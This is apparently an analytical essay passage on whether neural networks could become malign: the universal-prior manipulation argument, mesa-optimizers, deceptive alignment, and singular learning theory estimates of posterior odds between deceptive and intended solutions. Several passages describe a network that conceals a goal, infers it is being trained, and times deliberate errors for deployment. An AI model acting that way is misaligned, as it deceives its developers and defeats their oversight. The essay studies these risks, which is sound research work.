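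In all three, the network must be able to represent the hypothesis, and the prior must give it enough weight. The hypothesis must also fit the training data and contain or acquire information about what the predictions are for. Something must also determine when the errors come.

| Premise | Simulated-world | Simulation-belief | Learned-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network can represent it | A universe with life in it | Reasoning about where inputs come from | Planning towards a goal |
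| It is cheap in the prior | The universe has short laws | General reasoning is compact | Search is a compact way to produce good outputs |
| It can tell what it is predicting for | Inhabitants simulate other worlds and find the user | The network infers it from its inputs | The network learns it from training data or context |
| It fits the data | Inhabitants copy the data | Simulators are expected to stay faithful until they interfere | Good predictions serve the goal |
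| Something sets the time of the error | Inhabitants decide | The network errs where it expects interference | The network decides |

The last premise differs most between versions of the argument. A network that believes it is in a simulation predicts what it expects to see, and its designers get a wrong answer because they don't share its belief. The network never decides to deceive anyone, so someone looking for a hidden goal in it would find nothing.

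The simulation-belief version also requires much less computation. One of Kosoy's critics objected that an inductor which finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is making terrible use of its resources. Kosoy replied that the inductor reasons about the attackers in general terms rather than running them, much as someone might estimate what most civilisations want without simulating any. If she is right, an inductor with too little computing power to simulate other worlds might still form beliefs about them.

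She illustrates the belief with a story about a being whom wizards summon to save their world. The being soon learns the world's simple laws, and the idea that she lives in a simulation does not help to explain them. But it does explain why she is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea water, since simulators would choose the viewpoint of someone whose decisions matter. Another participant found it hard to imagine believing any such argument with more than 95% confidence. Kosoy answered that his doubt only reflected how little anyone knows about the subject. She asked him to suppose that the habits of simulators explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

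Nobody has found evidence of that kind. Training would also do little to instill the belief, or to remove it if it arose from reasoning that was useful elsewhere, because the belief changes no prediction until the simulators are expected to interfere.

### Search as a compact policy

The learned-goal version has its own history, which includes *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. It calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, a term that refers to the whole network and not to a small agent hidden in part of it.

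They took the connection with the universal prior from Christiano. They thought an optimiser was a more plausible result if training looked for the shortest program that solves a task. In their example, listing every turn of one path through a long maze takes many bits, but a routine that can solve any maze is fairly short. A training process that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver, even if the training data contained only one maze.

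Variety in the task has a similar effect. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of choosing a good policy in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining policies. Let training have P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search when it runs costs f(x) of the P bits, and training spreads the rest over all N situations. Each situation then receives

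(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Suppose that every bit of search costs 1,000 bits of training, so that f(x) = 1,000x. The total becomes P/N + x(1 − 1,000/N), which grows with x only if N is above 1,000. Below that number training does better to tune fixed responses, and above it training does better to build a searcher. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

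*Risks from Learned Optimization* also gives reasons why training might not produce a network that searches. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach such a network only if each step along the way is an improvement, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. A penalty on running time favours stored responses over search. Evolution had to fit the plan of a brain into DNA, which rewards compactness, whereas deep learning sets each weight directly. The paper concludes that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether later ones would.

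Search alone does not make a network malign, but training selects a network by its outputs, so it can't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same outputs on the training data. In another example from the paper, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and we can tell which only by testing it in a maze with a blue door. The extreme case, called deceptive alignment, is a capable network that behaves as if it had the intended objective although it has another. Such a network is a malign hypothesis in the sense used for M, although it involves no simulated universe or distant civilisation.

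### Kosoy on bounded simplicity priors

Kosoy has argued that an honest model of the data often won't be simpler than a network with its own goal. She considers a network trained to imitate people and assumes that it works roughly like Bayesian inference with a bounded simplicity prior. Such a prior favours short descriptions about as strongly as M does, but it also excludes or penalises hypotheses that need too much computation.

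The intended way for a network to imitate a person is to contain a model of that person's brain. The networks of the time were too small for this, but Kosoy expects larger ones to reach a condition she calls pseudorealizability, in which the brain model fits in the network but has a tiny prior probability because its description is very long. Much of that length is avoidable in principle, because a reasoner who understood evolution could infer some of the brain's properties instead of storing them.

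The intended hypothesis cannot easily make the same saving. To derive the brain from evolution, it would have to model the world that produced the brain, which takes far too much computation. It would also need bridge rules that pick the brain out of that world and connect it to the data. Kosoy concludes that honest imitation carries a heavy penalty compared with hypotheses that are themselves agents and reason better than the learning process that found them.

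A better reasoner needn't have goals, and Kosoy's reason for thinking it will is the weakest step in her argument. She relies on infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning for agents that cannot model their whole environment. She says that in this theory, reasoning of the required quality is partly inseparable from reasoning about what to do. Someone who doesn't accept the theory could grant all the earlier steps and still expect a sophisticated inference engine with no goals. Cohen's direct search for important predictors raised the same difficulty for M.

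Her assumption about the prior is also open to doubt. When another participant asked why she thought transformers, the networks behind current language models, had a bounded simplicity prior, she explained the term but gave no evidence that it describes transformers. A network's prior assigns weight by volume, and the lookup table that Lau and colleagues constructed shows that a large volume doesn't guarantee a short description.

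The same participant suggested that a prior favouring fast programs would be a better guide. Gradient descent is simple to describe but takes enormous computation, so a network that must answer quickly may be unable to run a learning algorithm as good as the one that trained it. Kosoy answered that an inner reasoner need not resemble gradient descent, and that running it would take little computation compared with emulating a brain. Someone else pointed out that ordinary training doesn't reward speed. A network has a fixed amount of computation per answer, and among the algorithms that fit within it, regularisation (a penalty that discourages large or numerous weights) acts more like a preference for simplicity.

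Kosoy's argument also leaves the timing uncertain. She expects the change to come before a system succeeds at any task that requires inferring facts about human brains from the wider world, but she could not turn this into a concrete milestone. Before she joined the discussion, one participant noted that the language models of the time seemed to plan because they imitated people who plan, rather than imitate people as a result of planning. He took each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that the change would come later than the person he was answering had expected. Kosoy's view is compatible with his observation, but it would be more persuasive if she said what observation would count against it.

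### When an inner learner is the shorter program

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct model of the world fast enough to meet the time limit takes 10^9 bits to write down, while a general learning algorithm takes 10^4 bits and learns the rest as it runs. In bounded induction, the learning algorithm would then start with an advantage of 999,990,000 bits.

Two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* argued about whether such an advantage is real. One of them had proposed replacing Solomonoff's method with a computable version that gives equal probability to all programs of N bits that finish within T steps. Short programs still get more weight, because a program that uses only its first l bits gets a share of 2^(−l) whatever the remaining bits are. He said this version keeps the original's main guarantees, including that its total prediction error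 exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most that program's length in bits.

The other commenter replied that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The remaining programs are then not scientific theories in the usual sense, and the method works only because it searches by brute force for something that predicts. He thought it could well find a more efficient induction algorithm with a more sensible prior. The proposer was content with any computable predictor that works well, and added that most of science consists of approximations that take little computation. He also doubted that the method would favor an inner learner, because if a general learner P1 ends up running a program P2, then P1 together with P2 is almost never the shortest way to write P2. The other commenter answered that a description of a moderately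 complex world can easily be longer than a description of many kinds of learner.

Both claims can be true because they leave out different terms. A program's posterior weight depends on its length plus its log loss on the data so far, both measured in bits. The direct model is 10^9 bits long, while the inner learner is 10^4 bits long but its mistakes add log loss while it learns. Suppose the inner learner is a Bayesian mixture that gives the direct model a weight of 2^(−k). Its log loss is then at most k bits more than the direct model's, by the same bound that Sterkenburg used for any list of predictors.

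If the inner prior is no better than the outer one, k is about 10^9. The learner's mistakes may then erase its whole lead and leave it about 10^4 bits behind, as the proposer's remark suggests. If the inner prior gives the direct model a weight of 2^(−900,000,000), the learner keeps a lead of at least 99,990,000 bits however much data arrive. An inner learner is guaranteed a lasting lead only if its prior fits the world better than the outer prior does, by more bits than it takes to describe the learner.

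Kosoy's argument gives a reason this could happen under a time limit. The shortest description of a brain may involve a world that is too slow to run, so the outer prior has to use the 10^9-bit description. An inner reasoner could use general knowledge about evolution to assign that description a higher probability without running the slow program. M has no time limit, so it can already use the slow program.

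However, the calculation does not involve goals. A harmless learner with the same prior would have the same advantage, and a goal would take some bits to specify unless it was already part of the ability to reason. The opponent worried that nothing in the method excludes a learner with goals, which could keep its average error very low and choose its few deliberate mistakes carefully.

### A network has no record of its training data

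A difference between programs and networks undermines much of this saving. In bounded induction, a predictor can base its millionth prediction on the 999,999 bits that came before. A network in ordinary supervised training computes its answer from only the current input and its weights. Gradient descent changes the weights between examples, but the training process does that learning, and the network keeps no record of earlier examples that an algorithm inside it could consult. In the Bayesian version, the weights don't change even between examples, because the posterior scores each fixed setting of the weights on every example.

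An inner learner of 10^4 bits would therefore start again from nothing each time. Suppose its predictions are worse by 0.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) than those of a network that has stored the knowledge. After ten billion tokens it has lost 10^9 bits, which is more than it saved by having a short description. After ten trillion tokens it has lost a thousand times as much. To avoid this loss, the network must keep the knowledge in its weights, and then its description is no longer short.

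Hubinger and colleagues expect that a network that can save and recall information is more likely to become an optimiser, partly because it can spread a long computation over several steps. They also mention networks that carry information from one episode to the next and so learn over longer periods, but in 2019 they called such designs completely hypothetical.

Language models weaken the reply because their inputs are long. A model predicts each token from all the earlier tokens in its context, and its predictions can improve as it reads without any change in its weights, which is called in-context learning. Within one context, the model is in much the same position as a predictor in bounded induction, and training favours weights that make good use of the earlier tokens. There is also evidence that networks can learn learning algorithms, since Hubinger and colleagues could already cite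 experiments in which recurrent networks, which pass information from one step to the next, had learned optimisation algorithms.

But a context of a million tokens can carry less than 2% of the 10^9 bits in the example. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits, so the whole context carries at most 17 million. Real text carries far less because so much of it is predictable. The model would also have to learn all of it again in the next context. So although in-context learning makes an inner learner plausible, it doesn't let that learner acquire a model of the world from scratch. At least 98% of the knowledge would have to be in the weights, whether or not the network had a goal.

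The reply is weaker against inner search. A maze solver needs no memory of earlier mazes, because the maze is in the input. Kosoy's reasoner is an intermediate case, since it must store general knowledge about evolution but can work out some consequences as it runs. It saves the bits it would have needed to store those consequences. That saving could be far below 10^9 bits, and no one has estimated it for a real network.

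Working out consequences also takes many steps of computation, and the length of the description those steps need depends on the architecture. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* reports the suggestion that networks without weight sharing are probably benign, because each step of computation needs its own correctly set parameters. A long calculation would then need as long a description as a long list of facts. Standard transformers have separate weights for each layer, but they apply those weights at every position in the text, including to the text they generate. The suggestion is therefore less reassuring about a model that writes out long chains of reasoning than about one that answers in a single pass.

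### How a network could know that it is being trained

The premise about knowing what the predictions are for is much easier to satisfy in the learned-goal version. Christiano's reasoners have to search through other universes to find out who uses M and for what. A language model can learn this kind of information from the human writing it is trained on, which describes how companies train neural networks, what a loss function is, how people test models before release and what they do with the answers.

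A malign network needs almost no extra bits for such knowledge, because a network with no goals also has to store it to predict text about machine learning. In the invented tally for M, the malign hypothesis needed 40 bits to choose one predictor among many. A network with a learned goal doesn't need those bits, because the predictions it influences are its own.

The learned-goal version therefore doesn't depend on the most disputed parts of Christiano's argument. It doesn't require that anyone uses M, that distant civilisations care about other universes, or that they can control an output they cannot see. But it also loses the original reason for expecting goals, which was that evolution in a simulated universe produces beings with goals as a by-product of short physical laws. In a network, training has to produce the goal, and the case for that rests on the compactness of search and on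 Kosoy's claim that good reasoning comes with goals.

The network would also have to apply what it has learned about training runs to itself. A model can predict text about training runs without representing the fact that it is in one. Even if it did represent this, it would need to distinguish training inputs from those it receives in use. Otherwise, it might make its deliberate error on a training example, where gradient descent would act to correct it.

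## The view that finite capacity removes the problem

The universal prior M ignores running time, so it gives a simulated civilisation the same weight whether its world takes a second or 10^100 years to compute. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and has a fixed number of parameters for storing information. Some people think such limits prevent a network from containing Christiano's manipulators. One way to test this is to impose the limits on M and see how much of his argument still holds.

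### Bounded induction

Lucius Bushnaq does this in Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT*. His method is essentially the computable one that commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* debated, with a memory limit added.

We can define a finite set of hypotheses by choosing a universal machine, a program length of N bits, a limit of T steps and a limit of S memory cells. The hypotheses are all 2^N strings of N bits, and each starts with probability 2^(−N). Each program reads an input and prints a probability that the answer is 1 rather than 0. The machine halts by itself after T steps, or when it reaches its last memory cell. After each answer, Bayesian updating shifts weight towards the programs that gave that answer a higher probability.

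Let p be any program that runs within the limits, and let C(p) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the same predictions within them. Over any number of examples,

total expected log loss of the inductor ≤ total expected log loss of p + C(p),

with both losses in bits. Suppose p has a description of a million bits and loses half a bit per answer. After a billion answers p has lost 500 million bits, and the inductor has lost at most 501 million.

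The inputs can come from anywhere and can change character halfway through, whereas Watanabe's formula needs independent draws from one distribution. The bound also doesn't require p to be the true source of the data. If the true source is too slow to run, the bound compares the inductor with the best approximation that fits. Switching to another universal machine adds the length of a translation program to the bound and requires somewhat more time and memory. This leaves open whether such a bound rules out a few well-timed errors. The bound also assumes that programs only print predictions, but one commenter on Wyeth's post noted that a program on a physical computer might tamper with the hardware.

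Bushnaq's prior doesn't explicitly favor short programs, but it still gives them more weight because the bits the machine never reads can take any value. With N = 1,000, a 100-bit program has 2^900 copies and a 110-bit program has 2^890, so the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight, as it would under M. The guarantee then follows from the bound for mixtures that Sterkenburg used, because p's share of the prior is at least 2^(−C(p)).

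Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, discuss the same idea for networks, where parameter settings take the place of programs. Bushnaq, the Lucius of the title page, suggests that a simple function corresponds to exponentially more parameter settings than one full of arbitrary details. He calls this an oversimplified story. The bound in the Goodfire post is more careful. Let the prior be uniform over a region of volume V, and let V(w, ε) be the volume of the settings whose log probabilities differ from those of w by at most ε on every possible input. After n examples, the Bayesian network's expected loss exceeds that of w by at most

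nε + log₂(V / V(w, ε)).

The logarithm is the analogue of program length. If matching w requires holding each of 1,000 parameters to within a sixteenth of its range and leaves the rest free, the logarithm is 4,000 bits. The bound doesn't show that functions with short programs occupy large volumes in any actual network.

### What the time limit does to the two hypotheses

Christiano's argument relies on dominance, which in bounded induction holds only for machines that fit within T steps and S cells. A program that computes physics from the beginning of a universe reaches these limits and is halted long before anybody evolves there to write a message. The program keeps its share of the prior, but its only predictions are those it printed before it was halted.

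A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argued that programs of this kind contribute exactly zero to any approximation of M that people could run. But the commenter thought Christiano was right about M itself, and that the manipulation would return for a user in some larger universe with enough computing power to run the programs to the end.

The time limit also excludes programs that simulate our own universe, including the intended hypothesis as Christiano stated it. Only approximations are left to compare. A program that predicts the next camera image from earlier ones doesn't have to represent a universe, so it needs no instructions for finding the camera in one. A bounded predictor may therefore not need the 300 bits for finding and decoding the camera, which were the main source of the malign hypothesis's lead in the invented tally.

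### How much computing a civilisation needs

This matters only if the limits are tight enough. The following estimate uses assumed inputs and does not come from the literature. It assumes that a group of manipulators consists of 1,000 human-like reasoners who work for 100 years, or about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, and that simulating each reasoner takes 10^15 operations a second. It also assumes that the network has 10^11 parameters active for each token, and that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

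| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 reasoners for 100 years | 3 × 10^27 |
| One reasoner for 100 years | 3 × 10^24 |
| The network's predictions for ten trillion tokens | 2 × 10^24 |
| The network's predictions for one context of 100,000 tokens | 2 × 10^16 |
| The network's prediction for one token | 2 × 10^11 |

The reasoners need about 160 billion times as many operations as the network performs over the whole context. The network's computation over that context would be enough for one reasoner to think for 20 seconds. The comparison underestimates what the reasoners need, because it leaves out the planet they live on, the evolution that produced them and the worlds they have to simulate to find the predictor. It also leaves out the network's comparisons between tokens, which might double or triple the network's total in a long context.

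The number of operations per second that a human-like reasoner needs is the least certain input. If 10^12 were enough, the group would still need 160 million times the network's budget, and a single reasoner would need 160,000 times that budget. Pooling computation across contexts would not help either, because the network's predictions for ten trillion tokens use, in total, less than a thousandth of the computation the group needs, and the network cannot carry a half-finished simulation from one context to the next.

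One reply is that the network needn't compute the reasoners' conclusions if it can store them. The reasoners might scheme for a century and end up with one page of instructions about which inputs to answer falsely and how. At one bit per character, a page of 3,000 characters is 3,000 bits, which a network with 10^11 parameters can easily store.

But the instructions then take up network weights that could otherwise vary freely. In bounded induction, a program with 3,000 extra bits starts with 2^(−3,000) times the prior probability of the same program without them. As long as the two programs make the same predictions, the data never change this ratio. Storing the plan therefore loses the saving in bits that the malign hypothesis had under M, where its inhabitants thought of the plan themselves.

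Stored information is worth the capacity it uses only if it improves predictions. In a language model, general knowledge about how companies train and test networks does this, but an instruction to give a false answer next year does not improve any prediction on the training data.

### Parameters of a fixed circuit

A more sweeping objection is that limits on M are irrelevant because training a network is a different kind of search. It came up in the debate on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a post about scheming by Belrose and Pope (2024). A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to gain power. Belrose and Pope attack the inference that training will probably produce such an AI because a wide variety of goals would lead an AI to scheme.

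One participant argued that deep learning adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time the designers have already chosen, and never searches over Turing machines or circuits of varying length. On this view, we can learn nothing about networks from Solomonoff's prior, from speed priors, which penalise running time, or from circuit priors, which penalise circuit size. An opponent answered that it is trivial to restrict the formalism to algorithms of fixed size. The first participant did not see how and asked for an example.

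Fixing the size of programs doesn't by itself remove a preference for simplicity. In bounded induction, all programs have the same length and time limit, but short descriptions are still favoured because of the unread bits. The opponent made a similar point with a puzzle about a learner given points on a straight line. A programmer can write the line in an enormous number of ways, for instance by adding comments to the shortest program for it. Counting functions instead of programs leaves this out. It counts the line once, against endless functions that pass through the same points and do something arbitrary elsewhere, and so wrongly suggests that the learner will memorise the points and miss the line.

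The objection is right that designers fix a network's running time. It is also right that someone has to show, rather than assume, that a network's spare parameters behave like unread bits. Belrose says that she does not mean Solomonoff's prior when she talks about simplicity, and that she was still working out in what sense networks favour simple functions. The two sides were closer than their tone suggested, since both accepted that one should count settings of the network's actual parameters. The opponent thought nobody understood the space of those settings well enough to count them.

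Someone in the same debate argued that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simplicity, because a bigger circuit has room for slow, compact algorithms that don't fit in a smaller one. If that's correct, finite capacity offers less protection as networks grow, as Kosoy warned. But the network in the estimate would have to perform 160 billion times as much computation within one context to simulate the civilisation.

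### Understanding a predictor more powerful than oneself

Nostalgebraist questions whether the reasoners could steer a predictor even if they fitted inside it. They are one of an enormous number of hypotheses, and they must anticipate what the predictor will do with all the others to control the outcome. If they could do that, the other hypotheses would hardly be necessary, because the user could consult the reasoners directly. Manipulation therefore requires a gap between the power needed to run a predictor and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. He grants in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that such a gap may be possible, but says the presentations of Christiano's argument he has seen never address it.

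The worry can be stated precisely for bounded induction. An inductor that runs each of its 2^N programs for T steps does 2^N times as much computation as any one program can. With N = 1,000, no program could reproduce more than about one part in 10^301 of that computation.

He raises two further difficulties for the reasoners. The first is that anyone who needs answers in practice will prefer a predictor that favours fast programs, and such a predictor will give little weight to a program that simulates irrelevant galaxies before it produces any relevant output. The reasoners can affect M, which they can't compute, but they can hardly affect the practical predictors that they can compute. The second difficulty is timing. If the reasoners simulate a world whose predictor runs their own program, they are simulating themselves. The simulation always runs more slowly than they live, because part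 of their world is doing something else, so by the time it reaches the moment when the predictor reads their message, that moment is already in their past.

The main reply in the thread is that approximate understanding is often enough. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the officials trust and where the other experts are weak, without building copies of the government and his nine rivals. Someone objected that the rivals can do the same, so only an expert who knows he is much better than the rest can expect to steer the decision. The defender answered that such games still have winners, and pointed out that a chess program can choose good moves while treating the moves far down each line of play as random.

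Nostalgebraist does not think approximation is so harmless here. In some physical problems, any correction, however small, completely changes the overall behaviour. For example, engineers who ignore the thin layer of slowed air along an aeroplane's wing get the forces on the wing wrong. The reasoners would be approximating a predictor that contains other reasoners with cruder approximations of their own, and he sees no reason to assume that the errors stay small at every level. His opponent thought that was a reasonable starting assumption, but was not certain of it. Neither had a mathematical model of the situation, and another commenter expected one to be difficult to build.

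The defender also conceded that a predictor would be safe if it already made the best possible use of its computing, because a malign hypothesis has to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it. The defender added that real learning algorithms are not that efficient and may find more efficient ones internally.

A language model seems to need far less computation to understand a learning process than to run it. If computing gradients triples the computation per token, training the network in the estimate on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is 300 million times what the network performs over 100,000 tokens, so it cannot replay its own training. But a few thousand words of prose can explain how people train and test such models. Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore strong against reasoners who need an exact simulation of their target, but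 weak against a network that only needs a rough idea of how developers will check its answers.

### What still fits within the limits

The simulated-world version does not fit within a network's capacity. This is an estimate, not a theorem about networks, but the uncertain inputs could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without changing the result. A world that ran on 2 × 10^16 operations could not evolve reasoners, so it would have to contain them from the start. A network that contains a ready-made reasoner with goals is a case of the learned-goal version.

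The simulation-belief version does fit within the network's capacity, since the network only has to reason about simulators, as Kosoy pointed out. The network in the estimate can read 5,000 tokens of argument about simulators in about 10^15 operations, a twentieth of its budget for the context. One commenter in nostalgebraist's thread still considers the problem irrelevant to real AI, arguing that it arises only in a system where a hard-coded module works out where the system probably is and the rest acts blindly on the answer. The commenter thinks an AI that grew out of a language model could notice the manipulation and discount it, as people can. That may be true, but it is a claim about how the model would reason, and limited computing power is not evidence for it.

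The learned-goal version fits most easily within a finite capacity. The network already spends its computation on finding good answers, and pursuing a goal may need little more. Deception probably takes some extra work, since the network has to keep track of both what is true and what it is pretending. A speed prior would penalize that work, but a fixed limit does not, because a program that uses all T steps has the same weight as one of the same length that finishes early. If a deceptive network and an honest one both fit in the circuit and make the same predictions in training, their relative weight depends on how much of the parameter space each occupies.

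## The view that loss geometry changes which solutions are favoured

Suppose an honest network and a deceptive one both fit within the limits and make the same predictions in training. M would give more weight to the one with the shorter description, but Daniel Murfet thinks description length is the wrong quantity for a neural network. He argued this in reply to *Proof idea*, a post in which Bushnaq sketched how one might prove that Bayesian learning on certain networks is a bounded form of Solomonoff induction.

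### The term that grows with the data

Like Sterkenburg, Murfet starts from the point that a mixture's loss bound holds for any weights, and that Kolmogorov complexity appears in the bound only because Solomonoff chose weights of 2^(−K).

In a continuous space of parameters, the prior contributes less. Troiani and Murfet quote a bound for regular models that goes back to the statisticians Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron. After n examples, the expected total log loss of the Bayesian mixture exceeds that of the true parameter w₀ by at most

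log(1/φ(w₀)) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I(w₀) + o(1).

Here φ is the prior density, d is the number of parameters, and I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. As n grows, the o(1) term vanishes and only the second term keeps growing. With 1,000 parameters and a million examples, the second term is about 5,990 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss when logarithms are natural). Making the prior density at w₀ smaller by a factor of 2^100 would add only 69 nats.

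Which of two solutions the posterior favours depends only on the terms that differ between them, not on the size of the whole bound. In a regular model, every solution has the same coefficient d/2, so the growing terms cancel and only the constants, including the prior, affect the comparison. In a neural network, the local learning coefficient λ replaces d/2 and differs between solutions, so the comparison includes a term that grows with n. Murfet sees no clear reason to care mainly about a constant when such a term is present. *Math for AI safety* (2026) accordingly defines a simpler solution as one with a smaller learning coefficient, whatever its number of parameters.

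The argument is strongest in the limit of unlimited data, because log n grows very slowly. At n = 10^8 it is 18.4, so a difference of 1 in λ is worth about 27 bits of program length. If one solution has a prior advantage of 1,000 bits, its rival needs a λ about 38 lower to offset this. At n = 10^13, it still needs a λ about 23 lower. A large enough constant advantage can therefore outweigh the log n term at any realistic sample size. Murfet and Troiani (2026) accept this in *Programs as Singularities*. They expect the lower-order terms may matter a good deal when the learner has to find a program, and they call the emphasis on λ a starting point for the theory.

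Another objection is that computers store each weight with limited precision, so the set of possible networks is finite. Murfet replies that continuous equations describe sound waves in a solid well, even though the solid consists of separate atoms. The posterior can likewise behave as if the weights were continuous when there is far less data than it would take to distinguish neighbouring values of a weight. The discreteness would matter once there was enough data to distinguish them.

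Bushnaq answered that nobody has to add a preference for short programs to the prior by hand, because a network that simulates a universal machine has more free weights when it runs a shorter program. He and Murfet ended up with fairly similar views. Both accept that description length can give an upper bound on the learning coefficient, up to constants that depend on the network, and that the coefficient may be lower than this bound.

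Troiani and Murfet's paper on Solomonoff induction relates the two quantities from the other side. Under Watanabe's conditions, they prove that

−log M(Xⁿ) ≤ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where Xⁿ is the data and the constant includes the length of a program that describes the whole statistical model. The proof constructs a single machine that works for every n. It divides the parameter space into cells, picks one at random according to the prior, and predicts with the parameter at the cell's centre. As more examples arrive, it moves to smaller cells inside the one it picked, fast enough that the error in the log probability of example t is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the probability that the machine gives to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the network's evidence.

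M therefore predicts the data at least as well as the network, up to a constant. But the reverse inequality doesn't hold, so a malign program's weight in M gives no lower bound on its volume in a network's parameter space.

### Programs with noisy code

Programs are discrete and network parameters are continuous, so comparing program length with parameter volume requires a setting that has both. *Programs as Singularities* provides one by surrounding each program with slightly unreliable versions of itself.

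A Turing machine is defined by a table that lists, for each combination of current state and tape symbol, a symbol to write, a state to enter and a direction to move. In Murfet and Troiani's version, each of these entries is a probability distribution over values, and the simulator draws a fresh sample every time it reads the entry. Ordinary programs are the points in the space of these distributions where every distribution puts all its weight on one value. With three symbols and two states, the space has 30 dimensions.

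The learner sees inputs with their correct yes-or-no answers and updates a prior over this space. Two programs that answer every input correctly have the same loss on every dataset. The posterior can still give them different weight, because the mass around each program depends on how much a little noise in its code raises its chance of a wrong answer. Murfet and Troiani show that near a correct program the excess loss K stays within constant factors of H, the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong answer. H is a polynomial in the noise probabilities and has the same learning coefficient as K.

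If an entry can't affect the answer, the loss is flat in that direction. If a small error probability ε in an entry makes the answer wrong with a probability proportional to ε, H rises as ε², and that parameter adds 1/2 to the coefficient when its effect is independent of the others. The coefficient is therefore at most half the number of parameters that can affect the answer. Murfet cites a 2021 theorem he proved with James Clift and James Wallbridge, that the length of a program's code is an upper bound on its local learning coefficient. To that extent the geometry favours short programs, as Solomonoff's prior does, because they leave more of the parameter space free.

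A program can be flatter than a count of its entries suggests. Murfet and Troiani work out one example by hand, a machine that accepts a string if it contains the letter A. They run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters made from A and B. H curves in 4 of the 30 directions. Of the 26 flat directions, 24 each change a single parameter, which has no effect to second order. The other two combine changes to several entries whose effects cancel.

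Error correction can lower the coefficient further. Suppose a program still gives the right answer when the simulator misreads its code up to C times. A wrong answer then requires at least C + 1 misreadings, which have a probability of order ε^(C+1), so H is of order ε^(2(C+1)). Tolerating one misreading turns a valley shaped like w² into one shaped like w⁴, which has half the coefficient. If noise can affect d parameters, Murfet and Troiani prove that

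λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

A longer program can therefore beat a shorter one. Suppose noise can affect 30 parameters. The shorter program uses 20 of them, each with an independent effect on the answer, and has a coefficient of 10. The longer program uses all 30 but tolerates any two misreadings, so its coefficient is at most 5. After 10^8 examples, the growing term alone favours the longer program by at least 10^40 to 1.

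The theorem shows only a limited amount about length, because it allows noise only in a chosen set of entries and assumes that the simulator reads the rest correctly. If noise could occur anywhere, an error in the last step would change the answer with no later step to correct it, and the code that corrects errors could also fail. Murfet and Troiani make no claim about the coefficient in the full space. Adding error correction might raise that coefficient, because the new code contains entries that also have to be right.

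The geometry also depends on the simulator. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognises part of a program and looks up its result in a table. The simulator never runs that part, so noise there doesn't affect the loss. Changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable theorem for the geometry. They hypothesise that the same ideas describe neural networks.

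The construction still supports Murfet's main point. Like the lookup table of Lau and colleagues, it is a case in which the posterior need not rank equally accurate solutions by length, but it involves actual programs. It doesn't show how often the posterior's ranking differs from the ranking by length in trained networks, or whether a malign solution would gain or lose when they differ.

### Odds between a malign and an intended solution

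Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the free energy formula to alignment. They compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one. If A and B are small regions around two solutions, then up to lower-order terms

log (posterior odds of A over B) = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n,

where L_A and L_B are the average losses of the two solutions on the n examples. In their hypothetical case, the misaligned solution has a slightly higher loss but a lower coefficient, so the posterior prefers it at small n. They suggest that aligned behaviour may be complex because it involves many contingent rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions, while a rough heuristic complies on most training inputs.

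Unlike a rough heuristic, a malign hypothesis needn't have a higher loss than the intended hypothesis. If the two make the same predictions on every training input, the term in n is exactly zero. According to *Patterning* (2026), the learning coefficient determines which of several algorithms with equal loss the posterior favours. The numbers and arguments below apply the formula to malign solutions and don't come from the literature.

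Suppose the malign and intended solutions have equal loss and n = 10^8. If the malign solution's coefficient is lower by 5, the log odds in its favour are 5 × ln(10^8), or about 92, which makes the odds about 10^40 to 1. If its coefficient is higher by 5, the odds favour the intended solution by the same amount. Ten extra parameters add 5 to the coefficient if the loss curves upwards independently in each. The coefficients of two quite different algorithms in a network with billions of parameters could easily differ by more than that, so the odds could be extreme in either direction.

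The assumption of equal loss matters a great deal. The table shows how much difference in average loss would cancel a given difference in λ.

| Difference in λ | Cancelling loss per example, n = 10^8 | Cancelling loss per example, n = 10^13 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ nats | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats |
| 1,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ nats | 3 × 10⁻⁹ nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 nats | 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats |

If deception made a network's predictions worse by a millionth of a nat per example, that would cancel a gap of 5 in the learning coefficient λ at 10^8 examples. Even when two solutions have the same expected loss, λ does not reliably determine which is favoured. If their log losses on a single example typically differ by 0.1 nats in one direction or the other, chance alone produces a total difference of around 1,000 nats after 10^8 examples. λ is decisive only between solutions that make practically the same predictions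 on the training distribution, as a deceptive network would try to do by matching a non-deceptive one.

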